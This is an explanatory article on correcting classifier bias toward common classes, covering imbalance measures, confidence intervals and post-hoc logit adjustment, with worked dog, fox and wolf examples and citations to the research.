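# Correcting a trained classifier's bias toward common classes by adjusting its output scores

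## Why trained classifiers favour common classes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It learns from examples that people have already labelled. In most real collections, a few classes have most of the examples and many others have only a handful each. A classifier trained on such a collection predicts the common classes too often. Engineers can respond by rebalancing the data, training the classifier differently, or adjusting the trained classifier's scores before it picks a class. The last method is called output correction, and it needs no new training.

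### From an input to a decision

A modern image classifier has two parts. The first, a deep neural network called the feature extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The second, the final layer, computes a score for each class by multiplying the features by that class's weights, summing the results and usually adding a constant. This raw score, called the logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The list of logits for one image is the output vector.

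A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier then picks the class with the largest probability. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so this is always the class with the largest logit.

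The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits in the example leaves every probability unchanged. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a gap of 1 means that one class is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Some models output only probabilities, but the logarithms of those probabilities can be used in place of the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows this for corrections that multiply all scores by the same number. It also holds for corrections that add a number to each score, because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that all classes share.

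### How the class prior gets into the scores

The class prior is the share of examples that belong to a class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an input is proportional to the class prior multiplied by how likely the input would be if that class were the true one. Only the second factor depends on the input.

Ordinary training teaches a model to combine how well an input fits each class with how common that class is, known as its prior. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the standard result that this loss is lowest, on average, exactly when the model's probabilities match the true ones for the data. On skewed data, the true probabilities include the skewed prior. For example, if all the pictures were blank,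 the best a model could do would be to output the class frequencies every time.

Suppose a training set holds 5,000 pictures of dogs and 50 of wolves, and the model is given a blurred picture of a grey animal. Pictures like this one are 20 times as common among wolves as among dogs, so the evidence favours wolf by 20 to 1. The prior favours dog by 100 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for dog, so a model that has learned its task perfectly will report "dog" with a probability of 83%. In logits, the prior adds log 100, or about 4.6, in favour of dog, and the evidence subtracts only log 20, or about 3.0. A sharp picture with evidence of 10,000 to 1 for wolf would still be classified as a wolf, so the bias falls on ambiguous inputs.

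Whether "dog" is a mistake depends on how common dogs and wolves are where the model is used. If there are still a hundred dogs for every wolf, answering "dog" produces the fewest errors. If dogs and wolves are equally common, about 95% of such pictures show wolves, and the model gets all of those wrong. Statisticians call this change label shift, meaning that the class prior differs between training and use while examples within each class look the same. Long-tailed benchmarks involve label shift because their test sets are typically balanced, and Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *BAPE* that this mismatch is why ordinary training misses the best decision rule for them. The same problem arises without any shift when the user wants every class to count equally, as in balanced accuracy.

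Bayes' rule describes an ideal learner, and real networks add a bias of their own. Training updates the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples, and common classes appear in more of these batches. Du and colleagues describe a result called minority collapse, in which the final-layer weights of rare classes receive weaker and weaker updates as the imbalance grows, and drift towards each other. Output correction can remove a head start of 4.6 by subtracting it. But if the weights for wolf and jackal have become nearly the same, subtracting a constant won't help the model tell the two animals apart.

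### Head classes, tail classes and the benchmarks

A class with many training examples is a head class, and a class with few is a tail class. Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning*, note that researchers now often use "long-tailed" and "imbalanced" interchangeably. The usual measure of imbalance is the imbalance factor, which Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, define as the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. The dogs and wolves above have an imbalance factor of 100.

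Five image datasets recur throughout the research. Cui and colleagues made CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT from two balanced collections of small colour images. They removed training images so that class sizes fall off exponentially, with imbalance factors from 10 to 200, and left the test images unchanged. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-LT (objects) and Places-LT (scenes) in a similar way from larger collections in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. iNaturalist 2018 contains photographs of species and is naturally imbalanced.

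| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance factor | Usual evaluation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | about 12,000 | 5,000 and 50 | 100 | 1,000 per class |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | about 11,000 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 100 per class |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50 per class |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 100 per class |
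| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 3 per class |

The CIFAR rows show the most common setting, an imbalance factor of 100. For Places-LT, Liu and colleagues reported a total of 184,500 images, but later users count far fewer. *To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019), for example, lists 62,500 for training, 7,300 for validation and 36,500 for testing. The last entry in the iNaturalist row comes from the official validation set, which Cui and colleagues used for evaluation. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 24,426 images in that set, or three per species. Per-class recall, the share of a class's true examples that the model labels correctly, can therefore take only four values for each species, so results on this dataset mean little until they are averaged over many species.

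Liu and colleagues also introduced the practice of reporting accuracy separately for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20). ImageNet-LT's 391 many-shot classes hold 77% of its training images, while its 136 few-shot classes hold 1.4%, based on counts in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (Sharma, Yu and colleagues, 2020).

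Imbalance greatly increases error on these tests. Cui and colleagues trained the same 32-layer network with ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at several levels of imbalance. Its error on the balanced test set was 6.6% with equal classes, 13.6% at an imbalance factor of 10 and 29.6% at a factor of 100. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 29.1% with equal classes to 61.7% at a factor of 100. Part of the increase comes from having less training data rather than from bias, since the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 at a factor of 100 keeps only about a quarter of the original training images. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) gave more direct evidence of bias in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They plotted the errors of ordinarily trained networks by class on CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and iNaturalist 2018, and found a strong bias towards the dominant classes.

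### Three places to intervene

Menon and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act: on a model's inputs, its internals or its outputs.

Methods that work on a classifier's inputs change the training data by repeating examples from rare (tail) classes, dropping examples from common (head) classes, or generating artificial examples. Methods that work on its internals mostly change the training loss. For instance, they penalize mistakes on rare classes more heavily, or build the class prior into the softmax during training so that the model doesn't have to learn it. Both approaches require a training run. Methods that work on the outputs are applied after training, and the simplest subtracts from each logit an amount that depends on how common the class is.

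Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Menon and colleagues use "logit adjustment" both for a change to the training loss and for a change to a trained model's scores. Zhang and colleagues, who divide the field into eight categories, place logit adjustment under network design and have a separate category for processing after training. From here on, "logit adjustment" means the version applied after training unless otherwise noted.

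### Why changing the outputs can work at all

Output correction can only use information that the scores already contain. If a network trained on skewed data had never learned what a wolf looks like, raising the wolf logit would make it answer "wolf" more often without making it better at recognising wolves. How well the correction works therefore depends heavily on where in the network the bias is.

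In 2020, Kang and colleagues split training into two stages. They first trained a whole network on the skewed data, with every image equally likely to be sampled. Then they froze the feature extractor and adjusted only the final layer, either by retraining it on class-balanced batches or by rescaling its weights. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) calls this work pioneering and notes that plain random sampling was, surprisingly, the best way to learn features, and that readjusting the final layer alone brought a large improvement. The features were therefore often good already, and much of the bias was in the final layer.

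The result has held up in newer work. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) started from a stronger model, trained with a loss that already accounts for the class prior. They froze its features and retrained only the final layer on balanced batches. Few-shot accuracy rose by 5.15 percentage points on CIFAR-100-LT and 5.83 on CIFAR-10-LT (both at an imbalance factor of 100), 6.92 on ImageNet-LT and 9.78 on Places-LT, though overall accuracy fell on ImageNet-LT. The features therefore contained usable information about tail classes that the original final layer had not used, even with a prior-aware loss. But retraining a final layer can change the direction of its weights, which adding a constant to each score cannot do, so these gains can't be used to estimate how much output correction would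 help.

Sharma and colleagues divided the classes into many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot groups and fine-tuned a separate "expert" network for each, starting from one model trained on all the classes. When they told the system which expert to use for each test image, accuracy on few-shot and medium-shot classes rose to the many-shot level. They concluded that competition between large and small classes is a worse problem than the shortage of examples. The experiment probably makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because choosing among fewer classes raises any classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, the few-shot expert had to choose among 136 classes, while an ordinary model chooses among 1,000.

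Zhang and colleagues, however, hold that deep networks trained on long-tailed images tend to become biased in the features themselves. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) tested three methods for learning features from long-tailed data by fitting a new linear classifier on top of the frozen features, a technique known as linear probing. Accuracy on common (many-shot) classes exceeded accuracy on rare (few-shot) classes by 52.7, 45.1 and 43.5 percentage points. Gaps this large suggest that the features do not serve all classes well, but they are not conclusive, because a linear probe is itself a final layer and will absorb the class prior if its own training images are skewed. The safest reading is that a large part of the bias lies in the final layer and is easily removed, while the rest, which varies by model and dataset, lies in the features and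 cannot be repaired by changing the outputs.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on this subject use the word "calibration" for two different jobs, and a reader who confuses them may reach for the wrong tool.

Confidence calibration means making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In Guo and colleagues' example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. They found that modern networks are usually overconfident, and that temperature scaling, a very simple remedy, works well. It divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature, which engineers choose using held-out labelled examples called a calibration set. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%.

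Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, which cannot change their order. If dog has a logit of 2.0 and wolf 1.5, a temperature of 2 turns these into 1.0 and 0.75, and the answer is still dog. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. To move any answers from head classes to tail classes, a linear correction must therefore do something else, such as adding 1 to the wolf logit alone.

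A classifier can be well calibrated and still favour common classes. The model that called the blurred animal a dog with 83% probability was perfectly calibrated for data with a hundred dogs for every wolf. Changing the temperature alone doesn't change any predicted label, but it does affect a correction that adds to or subtracts from the logits, because it sets how large the logits are relative to that correction.

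In the other sense, calibration means removing the bias towards head classes. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* describes SimCal, a method that retrains the final layer with class-balanced sampling, as "calibrating the classification head", and Zhang and colleagues classify a group of score adjustments as "logits calibration". Methods of this kind are meant to change which class gets the highest score.

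## Decide what fair treatment of classes means and measure the bias

A classifier can label 96% of pictures correctly and still miss most examples of a rare class. Whether that is a fault depends on how common each class is where the classifier will be used and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Engineers therefore need to choose a measure of performance before they correct the classifier, since a change that improves one measure often worsens another.

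### The measures, worked on one confusion matrix

Suppose a model sorts photographs into dogs, foxes and wolves, and its developers test it on 1,000 labelled pictures. A confusion matrix counts the results, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. This is the matrix for model A:

| True class | Answer "dog" | Answer "fox" | Answer "wolf" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 891 | 9 | 0 | 900 |
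| Fox | 27 | 63 | 0 | 90 |
| Wolf | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 923 | 74 | 3 | 1,000 |

Let n_kk be the number of class-k pictures the model labels correctly, n_k the row total, m_k the column total, N the number of pictures and K the number of classes.

Overall accuracy is (n_11 + … + n_KK) / N, here 957 / 1,000 or 95.7%. A program that answered "dog" every time would already reach 90%, which is why Menon and colleagues reject plain error as a measure for skewed data.

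Per-class recall is r_k = n_kk / n_k. Model A's recall is 99% for dogs, 70% for foxes and 30% for wolves. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls, (r_1 + … + r_K) / K, which is 66.3% for Model A. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls it macro recall and shows that any classifier that guesses without looking at the input has an expected score of exactly 1/K. The program that always answers "dog" gets 33.3%. Worst-class recall is the smallest r_k, which is 30% for Model A.

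Two other measures describe how unequal the recalls are. The standard deviation of class recall is √(((r_1 − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²) / K), where r̄ is the balanced accuracy. For model A it is 28.3 percentage points. The average pairwise gap, which Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, named Contextual Oddity Bias or COBias, is

COBias = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × the sum of |r_i − r_j| over all pairs of classes.

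Model A's gaps are 29, 40 and 69 points, so its COBias is 46. Lin and You, who also built a correction that minimises COBias, asked the language model Llama-2-13B to sort news stories into four topics. Before correction, it labelled 822 of 1,240 technology stories as business news. Its recall was 19% for technology and 97% for business, although the test set had about the same number of stories on each topic.

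Both measures of spread can mislead on their own. A model with 30% recall in every class has a standard deviation and a COBias of zero, even though it misclassifies 70% of the examples in each class.

Precision, n_kk / m_k, is the share of the model's answers of class k that are correct. For model A it is 96.5% for "dog", 85.1% for "fox" and 100% for "wolf", though the model answered "wolf" only three times. F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and recall, or 2n_kk / (n_k + m_k). The three F1 scores are 97.8%, 76.8% and 46.2%, and their average, called macro F1, is 73.6%. Opitz warns that some researchers use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which would be 77.7% here and can differ from the usual version by as much as 50 points. Opitz also found that fewer than a quarter of 42 overview papers from recent language-processing competitions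 gave a formula for their measure.

### Two models, ranked differently

On the same test, Model B labels 810 dogs correctly and mislabels 63 as "fox" and 27 as "wolf". It labels 72 foxes correctly and mislabels 9 as "dog" and 9 as "wolf". It labels 7 wolves correctly and mislabels 1 as "dog" and 2 as "fox".

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.3% | 80.0% |
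| Worst-class recall | 30% | 70% |
| Standard deviation of recall | 28.3 points | 8.2 points |
| COBias | 46.0 points | 13.3 points |
| Precision for "wolf" | 100% | 16.3% |
| Macro F1 | 73.6% | 61.3% |

Model B finds four more wolves and nine more foxes but misclassifies 81 more dogs. Of its 43 "wolf" answers, 36 are wrong. A park ranger who wants to know about every possible wolf might accept that, but someone sorting a photo archive probably wouldn't.

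Macro F1 needs careful interpretation because it uses precision, which depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If the test set had equal numbers of dogs, foxes and wolves, and each model kept the same error rates within each class, macro F1 would be 63.5% for model A and 79.8% for model B, reversing their order. Recall and any measure calculated from recall alone would stay the same.

Opitz gives an example from a 2017 competition to sort tweets as positive, negative or neutral, where the organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy. One of the joint winners scored 68.1%, with recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed entry scored 66.9%, but its recalls were 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and its overall accuracy was higher. It would have easily beaten that winner on worst-class recall or COBias.

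### When favouring common classes is right

Picking the most probable class minimizes the chance of error on each input. So if the class mix in use matches the mix in training, all errors are equally serious, and the model's probabilities are accurate, the uncorrected rule is already the best one, and changing its answers can only add errors on average. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that using overall accuracy as the measure also assumes that false positives and false negatives are equally serious and that the test data resemble the data met in use.

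Under label shift, you can work out how a change in the class mix would affect a model's accuracy by multiplying each class's recall by its share of the new mix and adding the results. If foxes still outnumber wolves nine to one, model A makes fewer errors than model B as long as dogs are more than about 59% of the pictures. Below that, model B makes fewer.

Balanced accuracy also implies a judgement about how serious each error is. In this test set, one misclassified wolf lowers it as much as 90 misclassified dogs. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Misaligned by Design* about weighting classes by the inverse of their frequency, which is right only for some preferences and some mixes of classes in the test set. Balanced accuracy is a good choice if the classes will be equally common in use, or if missing a rare one really is that much worse, but skewed data alone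 are not a reason to adopt it.

### Choosing a threshold when errors cost different amounts

People who can put numbers on the costs can use them directly instead of balanced accuracy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) defines C(i, j) as the cost of answering i when the truth is j. The expected cost of answering i is the sum, over every class j, of the probability of j times C(i, j). The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more probable.

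With two classes, negative (0) and positive (1), this becomes a threshold. The best answer is "positive" whenever its probability is at least

p* = (C(1,0) − C(0,0)) / (C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1)).

If correct answers have zero cost, the threshold p* is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5. Autor and colleagues use the example of pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a missed case 99 times as costly as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1%. The blurred grey animal had an 83% probability of being a dog and a 17% probability, or one in six, of being a wolf. Calling it a wolf is the better decision if missing a wolf costs more than five times as much as a false alarm.

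Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. A German credit dataset came with a table that assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, though a refusal leaves the bank with the same money either way. Correcting the table leaves the threshold at one in six but changes the total costs. Elkan describes two sets of four customers whose results for the bank differ by 8, but the difference is 6 when calculated from the published table.

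A common shortcut gives each class one weight based on its costs, but Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found that this often helps little with more than two classes unless the costs are consistent with one another. Suppose calling a wolf a dog is ten times as bad as the reverse, calling a fox a dog is as bad as the reverse, and calling a wolf a fox is twice as bad as the reverse. The first two comparisons require wolves to weigh ten times as much as foxes, but the third requires them to weigh only twice as much, so no set of weights fits. A class offset has the same limit because it is also one number per class, so it is safer to calculate the full expected cost of each answer.

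All of this depends on the model's probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold guarantees nothing about error rates if the model is overconfident. But Flores and colleagues note that the probabilities need to be accurate only at the threshold, as long as the others fall on the correct side of it. When a model ranks inputs well but its probabilities are too extreme, Elkan recommends choosing the threshold by experiment.

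Elkan advised against building the costs into training in 2001, and Autor and colleagues have since tested that advice with modern networks. They trained one set of models on chest X-rays with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, and another with no weights, whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. The adjusted models did better on the weighted loss itself, in every run and at every stage of training. A second experiment, on CIFAR images, also favoured adjusting afterwards. They attribute this to heavy weights pushing all predictions towards pneumonia, which leaves less to gain from telling one X-ray from another. Two applications don't settle the matter for every dataset, but they do show that the costs can safely be applied after training.

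### Fairness to classes and fairness to people

Researchers on class imbalance often describe their aim as fairness, by which they mean fairness between labels. For example, Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, want to improve accuracy on categories such as "Nature", for which Llama-2-13B had 28% accuracy on a 14-class task where its overall accuracy was 88%. Fairness more commonly refers to groups of people, and a model can have one kind without the other.

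Suppose a clinic's model finds 80 of 100 melanomas and correctly clears 80% of harmless moles. Recall is 80% for both classes, so the model's COBias is zero. But 80 of the melanoma patients have light skin and 20 have dark skin, and the model finds 72 melanomas in the lighter group and 8 in the darker. Recall for melanoma is therefore 90% in the lighter group and 40% in the darker. A class offset adds the same amount to every patient's melanoma score, so it may raise recall in both groups without narrowing the gap between them.

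To find such a gap, engineers have to calculate recall for each class within each group. Autor and colleagues cite several studies which found that, for this problem too, training a model without constraints and adjusting its decisions afterwards is better. Equalising recall between classes is no substitute for those adjustments, which aim explicitly at balance between groups.

### Splitting the data and tabulating recall

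Measuring and correcting the bias takes three separate sets of labelled examples. Engineers fit the model's weights on the training set, choose the correction on the calibration set, and use the test set once, at the end. If they tried twenty corrections on the test set and kept the best, their choice would partly reflect chance, and the reported recall would be too high. The risk is greatest for tail classes, where a single picture can change recall by ten percentage points.

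Lin and You separated these roles by fitting their class weights on an optimisation set drawn from each benchmark's training data, tuning the method's settings on a development set and reporting results on the test set. They could use training data because they had not trained the language model on it. A network's own training images are unsuitable for fitting such weights because the network has already learned from them, so its scores look better on them than they will on new images.

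It helps to split each class separately, so that every class appears in all three sets, and to keep near-duplicates, such as several photographs of one wolf, in the same set. If only recall matters, the calibration and test sets can have a different class mix from the one expected in use. For accuracy, precision and F1, the sets must match the expected mix, or the engineers must reweight the counts.

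The basic report is a table of recall with the classes in order of training size:

| Class | Training images | Test images | Recall of model A (95% interval) | Recall of model B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9,000 | 900 | 99% (98–99%) | 90% (88–92%) |
| Fox | 900 | 90 | 70% (60–78%) | 80% (71–87%) |
| Wolf | 100 | 10 | 30% (11–60%) | 70% (40–89%) |

A steady fall in recall down the table suggests a bias towards head classes. If a large class does badly and a small one does well, the cause is more likely something else, such as two classes that look alike. Another quick check is to compare how often a model predicts each class with how many true examples that class has. Model A, for instance, predicts "wolf" 3 times for 10 wolves and "dog" 923 times for 900 dogs. With hundreds of classes, the table can have a row for each of the many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot groups instead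 of each class, and Opitz suggests also reporting the variance across classes.

### How far to trust recall on a small class

Ten wolves are very few. The usual textbook interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, behaves badly with so little data: if a model got all ten right, it would run from 100% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several methods in simulations and found the Wald interval among the least accurate. The Wilson interval did better. For a recall r measured on n true examples of a class, its limits are

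(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 right out of 10, the top line is 0.892 ± 0.343 and the bottom line is 1.384, which gives about 40% to 89%. The formula acts roughly as if the test had included two more correct answers and two more wrong ones, so a perfect score on ten pictures gives 72% to 100%.

The two models' intervals for wolves overlap widely. Because both models were tested on the same ten pictures, a sharper comparison uses only the pictures on which they differ. Even if model B correctly classified every wolf that model A did and four more, two equally good models would produce a four-to-nil split, in one direction or the other, one time in eight by chance. Estimating a recall near 70% to within 10 points either way takes about 80 examples of the class, and estimating it to within 5 points takes about 320. Those examples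 should be independent. Anglin shows that when many texts come from the same few people, the interval must be calculated from a smaller, effective sample size, and the same reasoning applies to many photographs of one animal.

Small classes also make averages over classes uncertain. The sampling variance of balanced accuracy is the sum of r_k(1 − r_k)/n_k over the classes, divided by K². For model B, the ten wolves account for 92% of this variance. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, even though the test set has 1,000 pictures. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 24 medical imaging tasks, measures that average over classes needed more test cases for reliable confidence intervals than measures that pool all cases.

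The bootstrap is the usual way to compute an interval for macro F1 and other measures that are not simple proportions. It draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But a class with ten right out of ten will have a perfect score in every redrawn set, so the interval for that class's score will have no width, even though the score is uncertain. To fix this, Anglin adds a few invented successes and failures to the data before redrawing.

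Noise biases worst-class recall downward and the measures of spread upward. iNaturalist 2018 has three validation images for each of its 8,142 species. A model with a true recall of exactly 70% for every species would, by chance, get all three images wrong for about 220 of them. Its measured worst-class recall would be zero instead of 70%, and the standard deviation of its measured recall across species would be about 26 points instead of zero.

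## Subtract the log class frequencies

Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's logit. The logarithm of a share is negative, so every logit goes up, and those of rare classes go up most. If the model's probabilities are accurate, choosing the class with the highest adjusted logit maximizes balanced accuracy.

### Where the logarithm comes from

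The blurred pictures of a grey animal are 20 times as common among wolves as among dogs. Suppose they make up 2% of all wolf pictures and 0.1% of all dog pictures. Answering "wolf" for all of them adds 2 percentage points to the model's recall for wolves, while answering "dog" adds only 0.1 points to its recall for dogs. Balanced accuracy gives both recalls the same weight, so "wolf" is the better answer however many dogs there are.

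The same reasoning works for any input and any number of classes. Let P(x | k) be the probability of input x among examples of class k. With K classes, answering k for that input adds P(x | k) / K to balanced accuracy. The rule that maximizes balanced accuracy therefore picks the class with the largest P(x | k).

A classifier estimates the reverse, P(k | x), which is the probability of the class given the input. Bayes' rule connects the two:

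P(x | k) = P(k | x) × P(x) / π_k,

where π_k is the class prior in the training data. P(x) is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which class comes out on top. The best answer is the class with the largest P(k | x) / π_k, its predicted probability divided by its prior.

Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, prove that this rule maximises balanced accuracy, which they call macro accuracy. Their theorem assumes that the test data has the same class shares as the training data, but this isn't necessary. Each class's recall depends only on what its examples look like, so the best rule is the same whatever the class shares are, as Menon and colleagues point out.

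The last step is to write the correction in terms of logits. Softmax makes P(k | x) proportional to exp(z_k), so dividing by the class frequency π_k gives a score proportional to exp(z_k) / π_k, whose logarithm is z_k − log π_k. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores, so the classifier should choose the class with the largest z_k − log π_k.

### The rule and its other forms

In practice engineers add a correction strength, τ, and pick the class with the largest

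z_k − τ log π_k.

Setting τ = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and τ = 1 applies the full correction from the derivation. The number of training examples in each class can replace the class's share of the training set. The logarithms of the two differ by the same constant for every class, so the predicted class stays the same. A class with no training examples has no finite offset, so the rule can't be applied to it.

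Balanced accuracy treats every class as equally common. If the classes in use will have some other known mix, with shares q_1 to q_K, the score becomes

z_k + log q_k − log π_k.

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula assuming label shift, meaning that examples within each class look the same in training and in use. If the classes have equal shares in use, log q_k is the same for every class, and the formula reduces to the full correction. If the mix in use matches the training data, the two logarithms cancel and the scores don't change.

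For a model that outputs probabilities, the equivalent correction multiplies each one by q_k / π_k, then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again. When all the q_k are equal, this is the same as dividing each probability by its class prior π_k and rescaling.

The target-mix formula also shows what a strength τ between 0 and 1 means. If the model's probabilities are accurate, subtracting τ log π_k is the exact correction when class shares in use are proportional to π_k raised to the power 1 − τ. For example, if the training shares are 90%, 9% and 1%, a strength of 0.5 is right for a mix of about 70%, 22% and 7%. Someone who expects rare classes to be more common in use than in training, but still less common than the other classes, can therefore write down the expected mix instead of guessing at τ.

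With two classes, the correction is a change of threshold. Let p be the predicted probability of the rare class and π its prior. The rare class wins when p / π is larger than (1 − p) / (1 − π), which simplifies to p > π. So if 1% of the training examples are positive, the model should answer "positive" at any probability above 1%, instead of 50%. This is the threshold that suits a missed positive 99 times as costly as a false alarm. At a general strength τ the threshold is

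π^τ / (π^τ + (1 − π)^τ),

which for the same prior and τ = 0.5 comes to about 9%.

### A worked example

Suppose a model was trained on 9,000 pictures of dogs, 900 of foxes and 100 of wolves, so the class priors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. For one picture, its logits are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.2.

| | Dog | Fox | Wolf | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Log class prior | −0.11 | −2.41 | −4.61 | |
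| Logit, uncorrected | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.20 | |
| Probability, uncorrected | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | Dog |
| Score at τ = 0.5 | 3.05 | 2.70 | 2.50 | |
| Probability at τ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 | Dog |
| Score at τ = 1 | 3.11 | 3.91 | 4.81 | |
| Probability at τ = 1 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 | Wolf |

The full correction raises the probability of wolf from almost 5% to 63% because the picture supports wolf more than any other class. Before the picture is considered, the probability is 1% for wolf and 90% for dog. The picture raises wolf to almost 5% and lowers dog to 78%. Dividing each class's probability by its prior gives 0.87 for dog, 1.93 for fox and 4.74 for wolf.

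The answer changes from dog, the most common class, to wolf, the rarest, when their scores are equal: 3.0 + 0.105τ = 0.2 + 4.605τ. The solution is τ = 2.8 / 4.5, or about 0.62. Fox never has the highest score, because it would pass dog only at τ = 0.65, and by then wolf is ahead of both.

If the model's users expected 70% dogs, 20% foxes and 10% wolves, the target-mix formula would give probabilities of 0.41, 0.26 and 0.32, and the answer would be "dog" again.

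### What the consistency result guarantees

Menon and colleagues describe logit adjustment at full strength as Fisher consistent for the balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. This means that if a model reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on the true distribution of the data, adjusting its logits gives the lowest possible balanced error. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues had already studied the question for two classes in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (2013).

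This result applies to an ideal learner with unlimited data, and it gives no bound on the error of a network trained on five pictures of a class. It also concerns only the average, so some classes may not improve, and recall may still differ between classes. If wolves are harder to recognise than foxes, the rule with the best average may still miss more wolves.

Collell and colleagues point out that the method's performance relies entirely on good probability estimates. The correction magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare classes. In the example, the model gave "wolf" a probability of just under 0.05, and dividing by 0.01 made that 4.74. If the model had given it 0.01 instead, the figure would have been 1, and the corrected prediction would have been "fox". An error of the same size in the probability of "dog" would have changed its figure by only about 0.04.

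The correction also assumes that each class looks the same in use as in training. If all the training pictures of wolves show snow and the model is used in summer, P(x | wolf) has changed, and no subtraction based on class frequencies accounts for that. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that calibration does not adapt the probabilities to a new class mix, so better calibration cannot replace the correction.

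Menon and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data where its assumptions hold. They drew points from two round clouds in a plane, with 5% of the points in the rarer one. They trained a linear classifier on 10,000 points, tested it on another 10,000, and repeated this 100 times. The best possible boundary for balanced error is a straight line through the origin, and with a suitable τ the adjusted classifier performed almost as well as that line. A linear model can represent the true probabilities exactly here, so the experiment confirms the derivation but does not show how far real networks fall short of its assumptions.

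### Why τ = 1 is not always best

Menon and colleagues allow other values of τ because real networks are often poorly calibrated. Dividing all the corrected scores by τ leaves their order unchanged. Picking the largest z_k − τ log π_k is therefore the same as picking the largest

z_k / τ − log π_k,

which is the full correction applied to logits at temperature τ.

An overconfident network has logits that are too far apart, so an offset of strength 1 is too small to change many answers. If the logits in the worked example were twice as far apart as they should be, the right correction would be to halve them and then subtract the log priors. Subtracting twice the log priors from the original logits gives the same ranking, so the right strength is 2. An underconfident network needs a strength below 1.

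With two classes, an offset moves the decision threshold away from 0.5. *Lev-3B* (2026), a paper on compact decision models, notes that a temperature preserves every decision made at a threshold of 0.5. A temperature can change decisions at other thresholds, so it can change them once an offset is applied.

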